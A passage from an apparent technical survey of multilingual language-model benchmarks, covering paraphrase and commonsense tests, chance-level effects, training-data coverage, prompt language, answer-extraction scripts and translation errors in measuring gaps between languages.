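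Translation quality matters more in the second procedure. The model works only in English there, so the difference must come from either the professional translations out of English or the automatic translations back into it. Whether the sentences in a PAWS pair are paraphrases often depends on the position of one or two words, and translating a sentence into Korean and back can easily lose that detail.

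The amount of training text does not explain how the languages rank. mC4 has about four times as many Japanese tokens as Chinese ones (164 billion against 39 billion), but the largest mT5 scores 2.7 points higher in Chinese.

Another possible cause is that the English pairs contain clues that weaken in translation. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a study of how to evaluate sign language translation, calculated how often a paraphrase in PAWS-X gets a higher BLEU score than a non-paraphrase. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, and a result of 50% would be no better than chance. The result was 70.5% in English, between 59% and 65% in German, Spanish, French and Chinese, 54.5% in Japanese and 53.4% in Korean. Word overlap therefore helps identify paraphrases in English but barely does so in Korean. A model finetuned on English pairs might learn to rely on this clue and then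 do worse in languages where it is weaker. Nobody has shown that mT5 did so, and part of the drop in Japanese and Korean comes from BLEU itself, which splits text in those languages into single characters.

### Prompted models and the chance level

mGPT and XGLM had no finetuning for the task, and their results look very different. Shliazhko and colleagues reused the ", right?" template from XNLI, with only "Yes" and "No" as possible answers. These are their averages across languages, by the number of solved examples in the prompt:

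| Model | No examples | One | Four | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 53.1% | 51.3% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| mGPT, 13 billion | 51.5% | 50.6% | 51.6% | 55.1% |
| XGLM, 1.7 billion | 50.3% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 44.2% |
| XGLM, 7.5 billion | 50.1% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 44.9% |

Because 45.4% of the test pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answers "yes" scores 45.4% and one that always answers "no" scores 54.6%. If a model answers "yes" to a share q of the pairs without regard to what they mean, its expected score is

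score = 0.454 × q + 0.546 × (1 − q)

which always lies between those two figures. Every score in the table is in this range or within about a point of it. XGLM's scores with solved examples are close to what constant "yes" answers would give, and the larger mGPT's score with sixteen examples is close to constant "no". The averages are thus consistent with models that gave nearly the same answer to every pair, at least in some conditions. This is an inference, since accuracy alone does not reveal how often a model answered "yes". It has some indirect support, because Shliazhko and colleagues did find constant answers when they inspected the models' output on another task, labelling the words in a sentence without solved examples.

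Lin and colleagues had already found that all sizes of XGLM stayed near 50% on PAWS-X, however many examples they put in the prompt. They suggested the high word overlap could be the reason. The template may make this worse because the second sentence repeats nearly all the words of the first. This makes it easy to predict after either "Yes" or "No", so the model's general bias toward one of the two words may determine the answer.

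*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for four sizes of XGLM and three of LLaMA, a mainly English model from Meta. The models' average accuracy ranged from 48.4% to 53.2%. When each model first translated the pairs into English, the range was 50.2% to 57.0%, and only three of the seven models exceeded the 54.6% that always answering "no" would give.

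When scores are near chance, the size of the gap between languages is uninformative. Suppose a model always answers "no" in English and always "yes" in Korean. It scores 54.6% and 45.4%, an apparent gap of 9 points, but it cannot do the task in either language. If it always answers "no" in both, the gap disappears and the model is no better. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM, given no examples, scores between 44.5% and 53.8% across the seven languages, a range almost exactly as wide as the gap between the two constant answers. Shliazhko and colleagues report that English had the highest accuracy on all their classification tasks, but on PAWS-X that is weak evidence of which language mGPT understands best.

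Sometimes a gap between languages appears only when a model starts to do better than chance. *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and Lango, 2026) reports zero-shot results for two small models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. The version with 1 billion parameters scored 56.2% in English and 54.8% in Chinese, while the version with 3 billion scored 69.7% and 59.6%. The smaller model showed too little ability in either language for much of a gap to appear, so the larger model's 10-point gap does not mean that it handles the two languages less equally.

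A better prompt can have the same effect as a larger model. *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs* (2023) reports results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. With a basic prompt, the model scored between 50.3% and 53.6% in all seven languages. With a more elaborate prompt, it scored 64.6% in its best language and between 54.6% and 57.4% in the other six. Both prompts used the same model, so the narrow range under the basic prompt was not evidence that it was equally capable in all seven languages.

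### BLOOMZ and mT0

A PAWS-X score for BLOOMZ or mT0 would measure how well the model had learned a task it was trained on, because Muennighoff and colleagues included PAWS-X in their multitask finetuning data. The versions finetuned only on English data have the same problem, since that data includes the original PAWS. Muennighoff and colleagues held out pronoun resolution, sentence completion and inference tasks such as XNLI for testing, so BLOOMZ's XWinograd score measures its performance on a kind of task that was not in its finetuning data.

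Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, left BLOOMZ and Aya, a similar model that covers 101 languages, out of their PAWS-X tests for this reason. PAWS-X could still be used to compare languages within such a model if the model's training data did not include the test pairs. The fair comparison would then be with mT5 finetuned on translated pairs, not with mGPT or XGLM.

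### Later results

Larger prompted models do much better than mGPT and XGLM. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Google's PaLM 2 performed well on PAWS-X in every language, with PaLM 2 ahead in each. Scores were highest in English, slightly lower in other languages that use the Latin script, and lower still in languages that use other scripts. Finetuned models show the same broad pattern. The study could not rule out that some of the prompted models had seen the test pairs in training.

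Recent encoders reach high scores with few parameters. *MrBERT* (2026) compares five multilingual encoders of about 300 million parameters, whose PAWS-X averages range from 89.5% to 92.3%. The largest mT5 averaged 90.0% after finetuning on English, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. *MrBERT* reports 89.5% for a small version of the older XLM-R, while Xue and colleagues list 86.4% for XLM-R, so the tests or the finetuning must have differed. In Spanish, the same five encoders score between 89.7% and 91.4%, and a version of MrBERT specialized in Spanish scores 91.9% with 150 million parameters. The 13-billion-parameter mT5 scored 92.6% in 2020, so accuracy in Spanish has not risen in these tests, but much smaller models now come close.

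Lasik and colleagues also tested Bielik, a Polish model with 4.5 billion parameters, in Polish and Czech. It scored 79.9% in Polish and 73.2% in Czech without examples, and 82.6% and 78.9% with five. PAWS-X has no Czech part, so they made one by machine translation and used a second, larger model to check the labels. They told the translating model whether each pair was a paraphrase. This may have kept the labels accurate, but may also have made the answers more obvious than in the professionally translated languages, so the true gap for Czech could be larger.

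Prompted scores can change sharply with the number of examples in the prompt, even when they are well above chance. Lasik and colleagues reported that the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.6% in Polish without examples, slightly more than in English, but only 46.9% with five. Taken separately, the two Polish scores would lead readers to opposite conclusions about the model's ability in the language.

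High scores have led some researchers to treat the task as solved. PAWS-X was part of XTREME, a widely used collection of multilingual tests, but its successor XTREME-R dropped it on the grounds that models already did better than people. Choenni and colleagues object that nobody had tested the task in most of the languages these models cover. They machine-translated PAWS-X and three other test sets into up to 198 languages. Across the four test sets, performance in the usual test languages was fairly representative of performance in other high-resource languages, but it led to overestimates of up to 7% for low-resource ones.

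## Commonsense tests in languages with little training data

The languages in XWinograd and PAWS-X all have plenty of digital text. XCOPA and XStoryCloze extend the comparison to languages with much less, such as Swahili, Burmese and Quechua. Both are parallel benchmarks that test common sense by asking a model to choose between two sentences, so random guessing scores about 50%.

### Likely causes and story endings

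*XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) translates 600 items from COPA, an English test published in 2011, into eleven languages and reserves 500 of the items for testing. Each item consists of a short statement and two possible causes or results. In one item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she is more likely to pour milk in the bowl or lose her appetite as a result.

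XCOPA covers eleven languages chosen for variety, each from a different family: Chinese, Indonesian, Italian, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese, Estonian, Swahili, Tamil, Haitian Creole and Eastern Apurímac Quechua. Languages with a lot of text tend to come from a few families and regions, and models transfer what they have learned more easily among related languages. A benchmark limited to such languages would therefore overestimate how well a model does in other languages.

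Each language had one translator, who first picked the likelier answer to every English item. On the test set, the translators agreed with the majority on between 94.8% (Quechua) and 100% (Indonesian) of items. Most disagreements in the smaller development set were over items that were also ambiguous in English, but two depended on knowing how American court trials work. Some everyday American things, such as parking meters and bowling balls, had no equivalent, so the translators paraphrased, borrowed a word or substituted something similar. For example, "faucet" became "pipe" in Tamil and Haitian Creole.

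In XStoryCloze, a model must choose the right ending to a short story. In an invented example, Ana plants tomatoes and waters them every morning, then goes away for three weeks in July, and nobody looks after the garden. In one ending, she comes home to dried-up plants. In the other, she is pleased that the neighbors watered them so well. Lin and colleagues created the benchmark to test XGLM. Professional translators translated the stories from an English test, StoryCloze, into Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili, Telugu, Basque and Burmese, with 1,511 test stories in each language.

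### Scores for mGPT and XGLM

Shliazhko and colleagues tested mGPT and XGLM on XCOPA by joining the statement to each possible answer with "because" or "so" and taking the more probable text as the model's answer. They published only averages across languages.

| Model | No examples | One | Four | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 55.5% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| mGPT, 13 billion | 58.2% | 57.9% | 58.3% | 57.3% |
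| XGLM, 1.7 billion | 55.5% | 56.8% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| XGLM, 7.5 billion | 55.5% | 60.6% | 61.4% | 62.5% |

Solved examples raised the larger XGLM's scores by up to 7 points but did not raise mGPT's. mGPT's training data does not include Chinese, Haitian Creole or Quechua, three of the languages in XCOPA, but the averages don't show whether this lowered its score.

Lin and colleagues reported a higher average for the larger XGLM, 58.6% without examples. The templates may explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues used the English "because" and "so" in every language, while Shliazhko and colleagues machine-translated them. The scores by language below, also from Lin and colleagues, are for the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM without examples. Languages are grouped by how much text they had in its training corpus.

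| Language | Amount of text | XStoryCloze | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 75.0% | – |
| Russian | high | 71.0% | – |
| Spanish | high | 68.1% | – |
| Chinese | high | 66.6% | 62.4% |
| Indonesian | medium | 70.1% | 66.6% |
| Vietnamese | medium | – | 61.4% |
| Italian | medium | – | 60.8% |
| Thai | medium | – | 56.8% |
| Turkish | medium | – | 56.8% |
| Arabic | medium | 58.3% | – |
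| Swahili | low | 65.0% | 57.6% |
| Estonian | low | – | 61.6% |
| Telugu | low | 61.7% | – |
| Hindi | low | 60.9% | – |
| Tamil | low | – | 56.2% |
| Basque | extremely low | 62.3% | – |
| Burmese | extremely low | 60.7% | – |
| Haitian Creole | extremely low | – | 57.0% |
| Quechua | extremely low | – | 47.4% |

The margin of sampling error is about 2.5 points for XStoryCloze and 4.4 for XCOPA. XGLM's score in Quechua is therefore not distinguishable from chance, and most other differences on XCOPA are too small to rank the languages. On XStoryCloze, English scores 14 points higher than Burmese, but scores only loosely follow the amount of training text. Arabic has the lowest score, nearly 7 points below Swahili, which has less text.

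Much of the loss in the weaker languages seems to come from the language rather than the stories. When Lin and colleagues machine-translated the stories into English and gave them to an English model of similar size, it scored 72.7% on those translated from Burmese. The English model also did better on the original English stories, scoring 81.2%, but the gap between its two scores was 8.5 points, compared with 14.3 for the multilingual model. On XCOPA, the same method raised the Haitian Creole score from 57.0% to 65.0%. It could not be used for Quechua, which Google's translation API did not yet support.

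### What leaving a language out of training costs

BLOOM's developers left several of these languages out, so scores for BLOOMZ give some idea of what omission costs. In its training languages, BLOOMZ averaged 72.5% on XCOPA, and in the omitted ones 54.3%. But the omitted languages might have been harder for other reasons, such as the quality of the translations. mT0 offers a comparison because its base model, mT5, was pretrained on languages from both groups. Subtracting mT0's drop from BLOOMZ's gives an estimate of the part due to omission:

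cost = (BLOOMZ included − BLOOMZ omitted) − (mT0 included − mT0 omitted)

Muennighoff and colleagues published averages for four benchmarks, all with English prompts. The table compares the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ with the 13-billion-parameter mT0. For XCOPA, the difference between the two gaps is (72.5 − 54.3) − (81.4 − 72.7), or about 9.5 points.

| Benchmark | BLOOMZ, included | BLOOMZ, omitted | mT0, same included languages | mT0, same omitted languages | Estimated cost |
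|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 72.5% | 54.3% | 81.4% | 72.7% | 9.5 points |
| XStoryCloze | 81.7% | 61.6% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 17.5 points |
| XWinograd | 60.1% | 56.0% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 4.4 points |
| XNLI | 53.0% | 45.7% | 48.2% | 48.5% | 7.6 points |

The estimate assumes that BLOOMZ would have dropped by as many points as mT0 if it had been trained on all the languages. This is uncertain because the models also differ in other ways. BLOOMZ is a decoder-only model more than thirteen times as large as mT0, which also has an encoder. mT0's base model, mT5, processed nearly three times as many tokens as BLOOMZ's. The two training corpora also divide their text differently among languages. The XStoryCloze languages missing from BLOOM's corpus are Russian and Burmese, and Russian is the second-largest language in mT5's. BLOOM's corpus might have had much less Russian even if it had included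 the language, so 17.5 points may be too high.

Finetuning also complicates the comparison. Muennighoff and colleagues finetuned mT0 on BLOOM's 46 languages, so neither model was finetuned on the omitted languages. Part of mT0's 8.7-point drop on XCOPA may come from this omission, and subtracting the drop removes that part from the estimate. If mT5's pretraining data also lacked Quechua, mT0's drop is too large to serve as a baseline and the 9.5-point figure is too low.

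Chance level also limits how far a score can fall, and BLOOMZ scored only 10 points above chance on XWinograd in its training languages. BLOOMZ lost 81% of its points above chance on XCOPA, 63% on XStoryCloze and 41% on XWinograd. mT0 lost 28% on XCOPA, 8% on XStoryCloze and nothing on XWinograd. The size of the loss is thus uncertain, but on XCOPA and XStoryCloze, the two tests with low-resource languages, BLOOMZ lost far more than mT0 both in points and as a share of points above chance.

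BLOOMZ did better than chance in languages its developers had not meant to include. To find out why, Muennighoff and colleagues took a random 1% of BLOOM's corpus, 51 million documents, and ran an automatic language detector on every sentence. They found traces of many other languages, often in English documents or code comments. Japanese made up 0.54% of the sentences, Italian 0.28%, Haitian Creole 0.12%, Estonian 0.06%, Russian and Turkish 0.03% each, Thai 0.006% and Burmese 0.00003%.

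Even a small share of a large corpus can be a fair amount of text. The researchers estimate that BLOOM saw about 20 million tokens of Thai but only about 110,000 of Burmese, though language detectors make mistakes and the smallest shares are unreliable. The "omitted" languages were therefore very rare in the training data rather than absent. BLOOMZ also depended on English prompts for tasks in these languages. When Muennighoff and colleagues machine-translated the prompts, its XNLI average in the omitted languages fell from 45.7% to 36.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%.

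### MuBench

Later benchmarks cover many more languages. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MuBench* by translating twelve English benchmarks, including StoryCloze and WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style sentences. They chose its 61 languages by number of native speakers.

OpenAI's GPT-4o did the translation and much of the checking. It translated each item back into English, rated how well the translation kept the meaning, and checked for leftover English and for questions that did not suit the other culture. If the researchers removed an item in one language, they removed it in all, which left 1,332 story items and 1,260 WinoGrande items per language. People checked samples in 15 languages, including Spanish, Japanese, Thai and Tagalog, and rated them highly. They did not check languages such as Burmese, where GPT-4o's translations are more likely to be poor, so a low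 score in those languages may partly reflect faulty questions.

The table gives average accuracy across languages for five of the models, with the difference from English in parentheses. Gemma, from Google, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are families of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | StoryCloze | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7% (−1.6) | 71.7% (−10.4) |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 79.1% (−8.5) | 63.5% (−13.3) |
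| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 71.9% (−15.4) | 59.2% (−18.8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61.9% (−22.0) | 51.7% (−14.7) |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.3% (−17.1) | 50.4% (−3.4) |

GPT-4o led the other models partly because it was tested differently. It answered instructions written in the language of the question, while the researchers compared probabilities for the other models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o had also translated the test questions, which may have helped it.

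Han and colleagues found that the gap between English and other languages does not consistently narrow as models grow. In the Qwen2.5 family, the WinoGrande gap widens from 3.4 to 18.8 points, though the smallest model is near chance even in English. GPT-4o's gap on StoryCloze may be small partly because the test is too easy, since the model scored 99.3% in English. Its gap was 10 points on WinoGrande, which is harder but, like other sets of Winograd schemas, also harder to translate.

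### The strongest models in 2026

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers 141 language varieties, counting some dialects and scripts separately. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it, and its 2026 results include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The parallel part of the benchmark has the same 103 questions in 131 varieties, covering everyday objects, space, time and simple counting. Each question has four answer choices, so chance level is 25%. Google's Gemini models translated the questions from English, and native speakers corrected the translations.

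The researchers had to drop six questions from every language. In one of them, the answer depended on whether sugar melts or dissolves, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. They also dropped two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye set, because this Nigerian language has no words for north, south, east or west.

In 117 of the 131 varieties, the best model for that variety scored at least 95%. The benchmark includes nine of XCOPA's eleven languages, and the best scores in these range from 98% to 100%. The two it leaves out, Haitian Creole and Quechua, are the ones with the least text in XGLM's corpus. The largest remaining gaps are in African languages:

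| Language | Best score by any model | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | – |
| Hausa | 99% | 1 point |
| Swahili | 98% | 2 points |
| Yoruba | 93% | 7 points |
| Lingala | 92% | 8 points |
| Bambara | 89% | 11 points |
| Urhobo | 66% | 34 points |
| Isoko | 60% | 40 points |
| Idoma | 37% | 63 points |
| Ekpeye | 32% | 68 points |

Each of the 103 questions is worth about one percentage point, so the small gaps in the upper rows mean little. A score of 32% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the best result in Ekpeye could be due to guessing. The table shows the best model's score for each language, so a user who relies on one model may face larger gaps.

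The machine translations, written by Gemini models, support the view that models are barely competent in some of these languages. Native speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question across all the varieties, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. The Gemini models evidently wrote these languages as poorly as the tested models understood them.

Open-weight models have wider gaps. The best one tested, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages.

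The other part of *Global PIQA* has 100 two-choice questions per variety, which native speakers wrote directly in their languages. Many concern local food, customs or traditions. In Lingala, the best models scored 92% on the parallel questions but 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, they scored 95% and 76%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign that the models know less about the culture than about the language. But the local questions vary in difficulty, and in Isoko the best score was higher on them (96%) than on the parallel ones (60%). The lowest score, in Burushaski, a language with no known relatives, was 59%, which is within the margin of error of guessing.

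Developers also publish tables by language, but mostly for tests of academic knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists results for Claude Fable 5.2 and three other current models on Global-MMLU, a test of knowledge in 42 languages, with each score given as a percentage of that model's English score. An earlier version of the page reported five sets of results for older Claude models, using professional translations into 14 languages. Those scores ranged from 92.4% to 96.8% of the English score in Hindi, from 78.3% to 91.1% in Swahili, and from 52.7% to 80.3% in Yoruba.

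Such percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is, because the test has four options per question and a model gets some answers right by guessing. If a model scores 90% in English and 72% in Yoruba, the gap is 18 points and the table shows 80%. If it only guessed in Yoruba, the table would still show about 28%. Even so, the older Claude results suggest larger gaps in Yoruba than the 7 points on the parallel part of *Global PIQA*. Those models were weaker, and academic questions may also require a better command of the language than everyday ones.

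### Why some languages lag behind

The amount of training text is the best-supported explanation. BLOOMZ did much worse in languages that were nearly absent from its training data, and Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that mT0 consistently beat BLOOMZ in Swahili because Swahili made up more of mT0's corpus. But XGLM's low score in Arabic shows that the amount of text is not the only factor.

Shliazhko and colleagues tested the effects of corpus size and script on mGPT, using perplexity instead of a commonsense benchmark. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of T tokens, and lower values are better:

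perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)])

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The researchers found no significant correlation between a language's perplexity and its number of training documents (p = 0.137 for the smaller mGPT and 0.307 for the larger). If anything, languages with more documents had worse perplexity. The researchers attribute this to the small corpora, which consist of Wikipedia articles on few topics, so new text from the same source is easy to predict. The result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of corpus size, and elsewhere in the paper they write that performance does depend on it.

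Script did make a significant difference (p = 0.012 for the smaller model and below 0.001 for the larger). Languages in non-Latin scripts had lower perplexity on average, so by this measure mGPT predicted them better. Tamil, Hindi and Burmese had some of the lowest values. Tokenization could explain this. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the word is a single token, its perplexity is 1,000. If the tokenizer splits it into three tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each, the word is as probable as before, but its perplexity is 10. A language whose words are split into many tokens can therefore have low perplexity even if the model doesn't predict its words any better.

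*Global PIQA* tests the effect of script more directly, because it has the same parallel questions in two scripts for several languages. The best scores for Hindi are 98% in its usual script and 100% in Latin letters, and the best for Tamil is 99% in both. Telugu has the largest difference, with 99% in its own script and 96% in Latin letters. Script therefore hardly matters for the strongest models in languages they perform well in. An unusual script may still be a problem in a small language. On the local questions, the best score for Manipuri is 91% in Bengali script and about 64% in Meitei script, but the two sets contain different questions.

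There is less evidence on whether tokenization makes models worse than on whether it makes perplexity misleading. Shliazhko and colleagues trained five small models that differed only in how they split text, then compared their perplexity, dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. The standard method, which merges frequent sequences of characters, had the best average perplexity at 6.9, and splitting text into single characters had the worst at 9.5. Using single characters would treat languages more equally but make overall performance worse. The published averages don't show whether any low-resource language would have gained.

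Models seem to do much better in a language with little training data if it has well-resourced relatives. *Global PIQA* rates how well-resourced languages are from 0 to 5. Faroese is at level 1, and Braj and Marwari, both related to Hindi, are at level 0, yet the best models scored 100% in all three. Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo are also at level 0, and Ekpeye is at level 1. Their family includes Igbo and Yoruba, but both have far less text than Hindi or the larger relatives of Faroese. The levels are coarse, so languages at the same level may differ widely in how much text they have. Relatives are not essential if a language has enough text of its own, as Basque has no relatives and the best model scored 99% in it.

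Limited capacity is another possible cause. Sharing one set of parameters among many languages can lower performance, a loss researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The loss should be smaller in larger models, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that every language they tested benefited from more parameters. But English benefits too, which is why the gap in MuBench did not reliably shrink. Among the open-weight models in *Global PIQA*, average accuracy on the local questions began to level off at around 30 to 40 billion parameters. Capacity probably limited mGPT and XGLM more than it limits current models, whose largest gaps are in languages with very little text and no close, well-resourced relatives.

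## What a score difference between languages measures

As mT5 grew from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, its paraphrase scores rose in both English and Korean. Whether the gap between the two languages narrowed depends on how one calculates it. The test itself can also cause part of a gap, through its instructions, the script that reads the answers, the translation, or questions that were in the model's training data.

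### Three ways to express a gap

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. Another compares how often the model fails in each language, and a third takes account of the chance level, c:

gap in points = English score − other score

ratio of error rates = (100 − other score) / (100 − English score)

share of the distance from chance to perfect = (score − c) / (100 − c)

The third formula gives one share for each language, and the gap is the difference between them. On PAWS-X, c is 54.6%, the score for always answering "no". The largest mT5 scored 96.3% in English and 83.9% in Korean, so the three measures are

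points: 96.3 − 83.9 = 12.4

ratio: 16.1 / 3.7 ≈ 4.4

shares: 41.7 / 45.4 − 29.3 / 45.4 ≈ 0.27, or 27% of the distance

The same calculation for all five sizes, using the scores that Xue and colleagues published for models finetuned on English, gives this table:

| mT5 parameters | English | Korean | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates | Gap as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 92.2% | 73.5% | 18.7 | 3.4 | 41% |
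| 580 million | 95.4% | 78.5% | 16.9 | 4.7 | 37% |
| 1.2 billion | 96.1% | 82.7% | 13.4 | 4.4 | 30% |
| 3.7 billion | 96.0% | 83.1% | 12.9 | 4.2 | 28% |
| 13 billion | 96.3% | 83.9% | 12.4 | 4.4 | 27% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the gap in points between Korean and English shrank by a third, while the ratio of their error rates grew. Errors per hundred pairs fell from 26.5 to 16.1 in Korean and from 7.8 to 3.7 in English. The gap shrank because the Korean error rate fell by more points (10.4 against 4.1), and the ratio grew because it fell by a smaller percentage (39% against 53%).

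The gap in points measures how many more mistakes per hundred a Korean user will meet. The ratio measures how many times as often the model fails in Korean as in English, and so shows whether progress removed errors equally fast in both languages. The rise in the ratio here is weak evidence, because it rests on only about 74 English errors for the largest model and occurs entirely between the two smallest sizes. The safer reading is that the gap in points shrank and the ratio did not.

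Faulty labels also distort the ratio. If 1% of the pairs had the wrong label in every language, a perfect model would still have a 1% error rate. Subtracting that 1 point from each language's error rate would leave the gap at 12.4 points but raise the ratio to 15.1 / 2.7, or 5.6.

Within one benchmark, the share measure is proportional to the gap in points, but it is useful for comparing benchmarks. On XNLI, the largest mT5 model scores 11.3 points lower in Swahili than in English, and its gap for Korean on PAWS-X is only slightly larger. But the chance level on XNLI is only 33.3%, so the Swahili gap is 17% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 27% for the Korean gap.

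### The language and wording of the prompt

Researchers have to choose a language for the instructions when they prompt a model. Sutawika and colleagues tested BLOOMZ and mT0 on the same questions with English instructions and with those instructions machine-translated into the question's language.

| Test | BLOOMZ, English | BLOOMZ, translated | mT0, English | mT0, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
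| XNLI | 53.0% | 37.6% | 48.2% | 39.3% |
| XCOPA | 72.5% | 70.0% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| XStoryCloze | 81.7% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| XWinograd | 60.1% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 66.9% |

BLOOMZ lost 15 points on XNLI when its instructions were translated, ending up only 4 points above chance, although the sentences it had to judge were the same. Using human translations of the instructions recovered less than 3 of those points, for a score of 40.4%. On XWinograd, BLOOMZ lost less than 2 points. The losses probably differ because the possible answers in XNLI are words from the prompt, such as "Yes" and "No", so translating the prompt also changes the answers whose probabilities the tester compares. In the other three tests, including XWinograd, the answers come from the question.

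BLOOMZ had also been finetuned only on English instructions. When Sutawika and colleagues finetuned a version partly on machine-translated instructions, it scored 49.0% on XNLI with English instructions and 43.9% with human-translated ones, which narrowed the gap from 12.6 points to 5.1. Scores with translated instructions therefore depend both on how well the model reads the language and on what language its instructions were in during finetuning.

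The choice of prompt template can reverse the order of languages. In the small XNLI comparison by Lin and colleagues, the larger XGLM scored 50.8% on English questions. With the English template, it scored 2 points lower in Chinese than in English and 13 points lower in Spanish. With templates written by native speakers, it scored 17 points lower in Chinese and 5 points lower in Spanish. The Chinese template seems to have been the problem, since the model also scored only 33.5%, chance level, on English questions placed in it.

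Newer models are less sensitive to this choice. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) tests system prompts, the general instructions that precede a question, in English and in the question's own language. Across three models and three benchmarks, the English prompts gave marginally lower accuracy and more variation between languages. The difference in accuracy is in the opposite direction from BLOOMZ's.

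Two teams can also get different scores from the same model and template if they translate the template differently. Shliazhko and colleagues ran XGLM with the published weights and code but translated the prompts with Google Translate. They could not reproduce some of the original scores, including those on PAWS-X and XNLI, and suspected the translated prompts. With four solved examples, they measured an XNLI average of 40.1% for the larger XGLM, while Lin and colleagues had reported 47.3%. The two averages may not cover the same languages, so the prompts may not explain the whole 7-point gap. Shliazhko and colleagues also found that the models' behaviour on a hate speech test depended on the wording, most of all in Polish. If a developer tunes a prompt in English and then translates it automatically, the tuning may benefit only English.

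### Reading the answers

When a model writes out its answer, a script has to find that answer in the text, and the script may work better for English. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that answers the script missed and faulty translations produced almost the whole score gap between languages. They tested models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much training text.

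The widely used script deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point. French answers may use a full stop to separate thousands, so the script would read "2.000" as 2. When Peter and colleagues fixed this, GPT-5's French score rose to 90.0%. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often answered in Bengali numerals, which the script did not convert. The better script alone raised its Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

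The rest of the French gap came from the questions. The researchers found mistakes in several languages, even though people had translated the questions. In German, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" had become "each additional glass", and another problem had lost the word "not". They also reworded 22 English originals that were ambiguous or wrong. With corrected questions and the better script, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is three questions. The ratio of error rates is 4, nearly the same as for the largest mT5 in Korean, but here it is based on only one error in English and four in French.

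Their correction method favours this result to some extent. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, then repeated the process or reworded the question until models could solve it. They checked that the new versions kept the relevant facts, but they may have replaced some accurate, difficult translations with easier ones. The test is also now too easy to show differences among the best models.

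Some gaps remained after the correction. GPT OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, still scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 97.2% and 85.2%. The test therefore caused most of the French gap, but the Swahili gap in these smaller models probably comes from the models themselves.

### Errors in translation

Machine translation lets researchers test far more languages than they could pay people to translate into. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects scores. It is a later account of the 198-language project on XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze described in the section on paraphrases. The researchers tested XLM-R, a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ and Aya, and compared scores on human and machine translations where both existed.

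The average difference between scores on human and machine translations was small, though the paper gives it as under 1.5 points in the introduction and about 2.6 in the results. The gap was larger in some languages. Aya scored 94% on the human-translated stories in Burmese and 86% on the machine-translated ones, but XLM-R scored 69% on human-translated XCOPA items in Estonian and 73% on machine-translated ones. The order of languages stayed much the same, with a rank correlation (1 means identical order) between 0.77 and 0.99 depending on the model and test.

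Translation errors can widen the score gap between languages because they are more common in some than in others. Rajaee and colleagues used a Gemma model to count the major errors in the XCOPA translations. The count averaged 0.67 per item in Italian and 2.30 in Quechua. Excluding items with more than two major errors narrowed the difference between scores on human and machine translations in some languages, left it unchanged in many others, and widened it in a few.

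These comparisons cover 25 languages. The others have no human translations to check against, and the translation system was weaker in languages with less text. On machine-translated items, BLOOMZ averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages that XCOPA includes and 54.3% in a wider set of low-resource languages. The researchers attribute the 8.7-point difference to XCOPA's selection of languages, but poorer translations in the added languages could account for part of it.

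Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated the cost of a translation error directly. They used science, maths and general knowledge questions that the translation service DeepL had put into 20 European languages. In one, the translation changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong. In another, the French word *Faux* turned "wrong" in the moral sense into "false". Language models marked the errors, and the researchers fitted this equation to the answers of eight other models:

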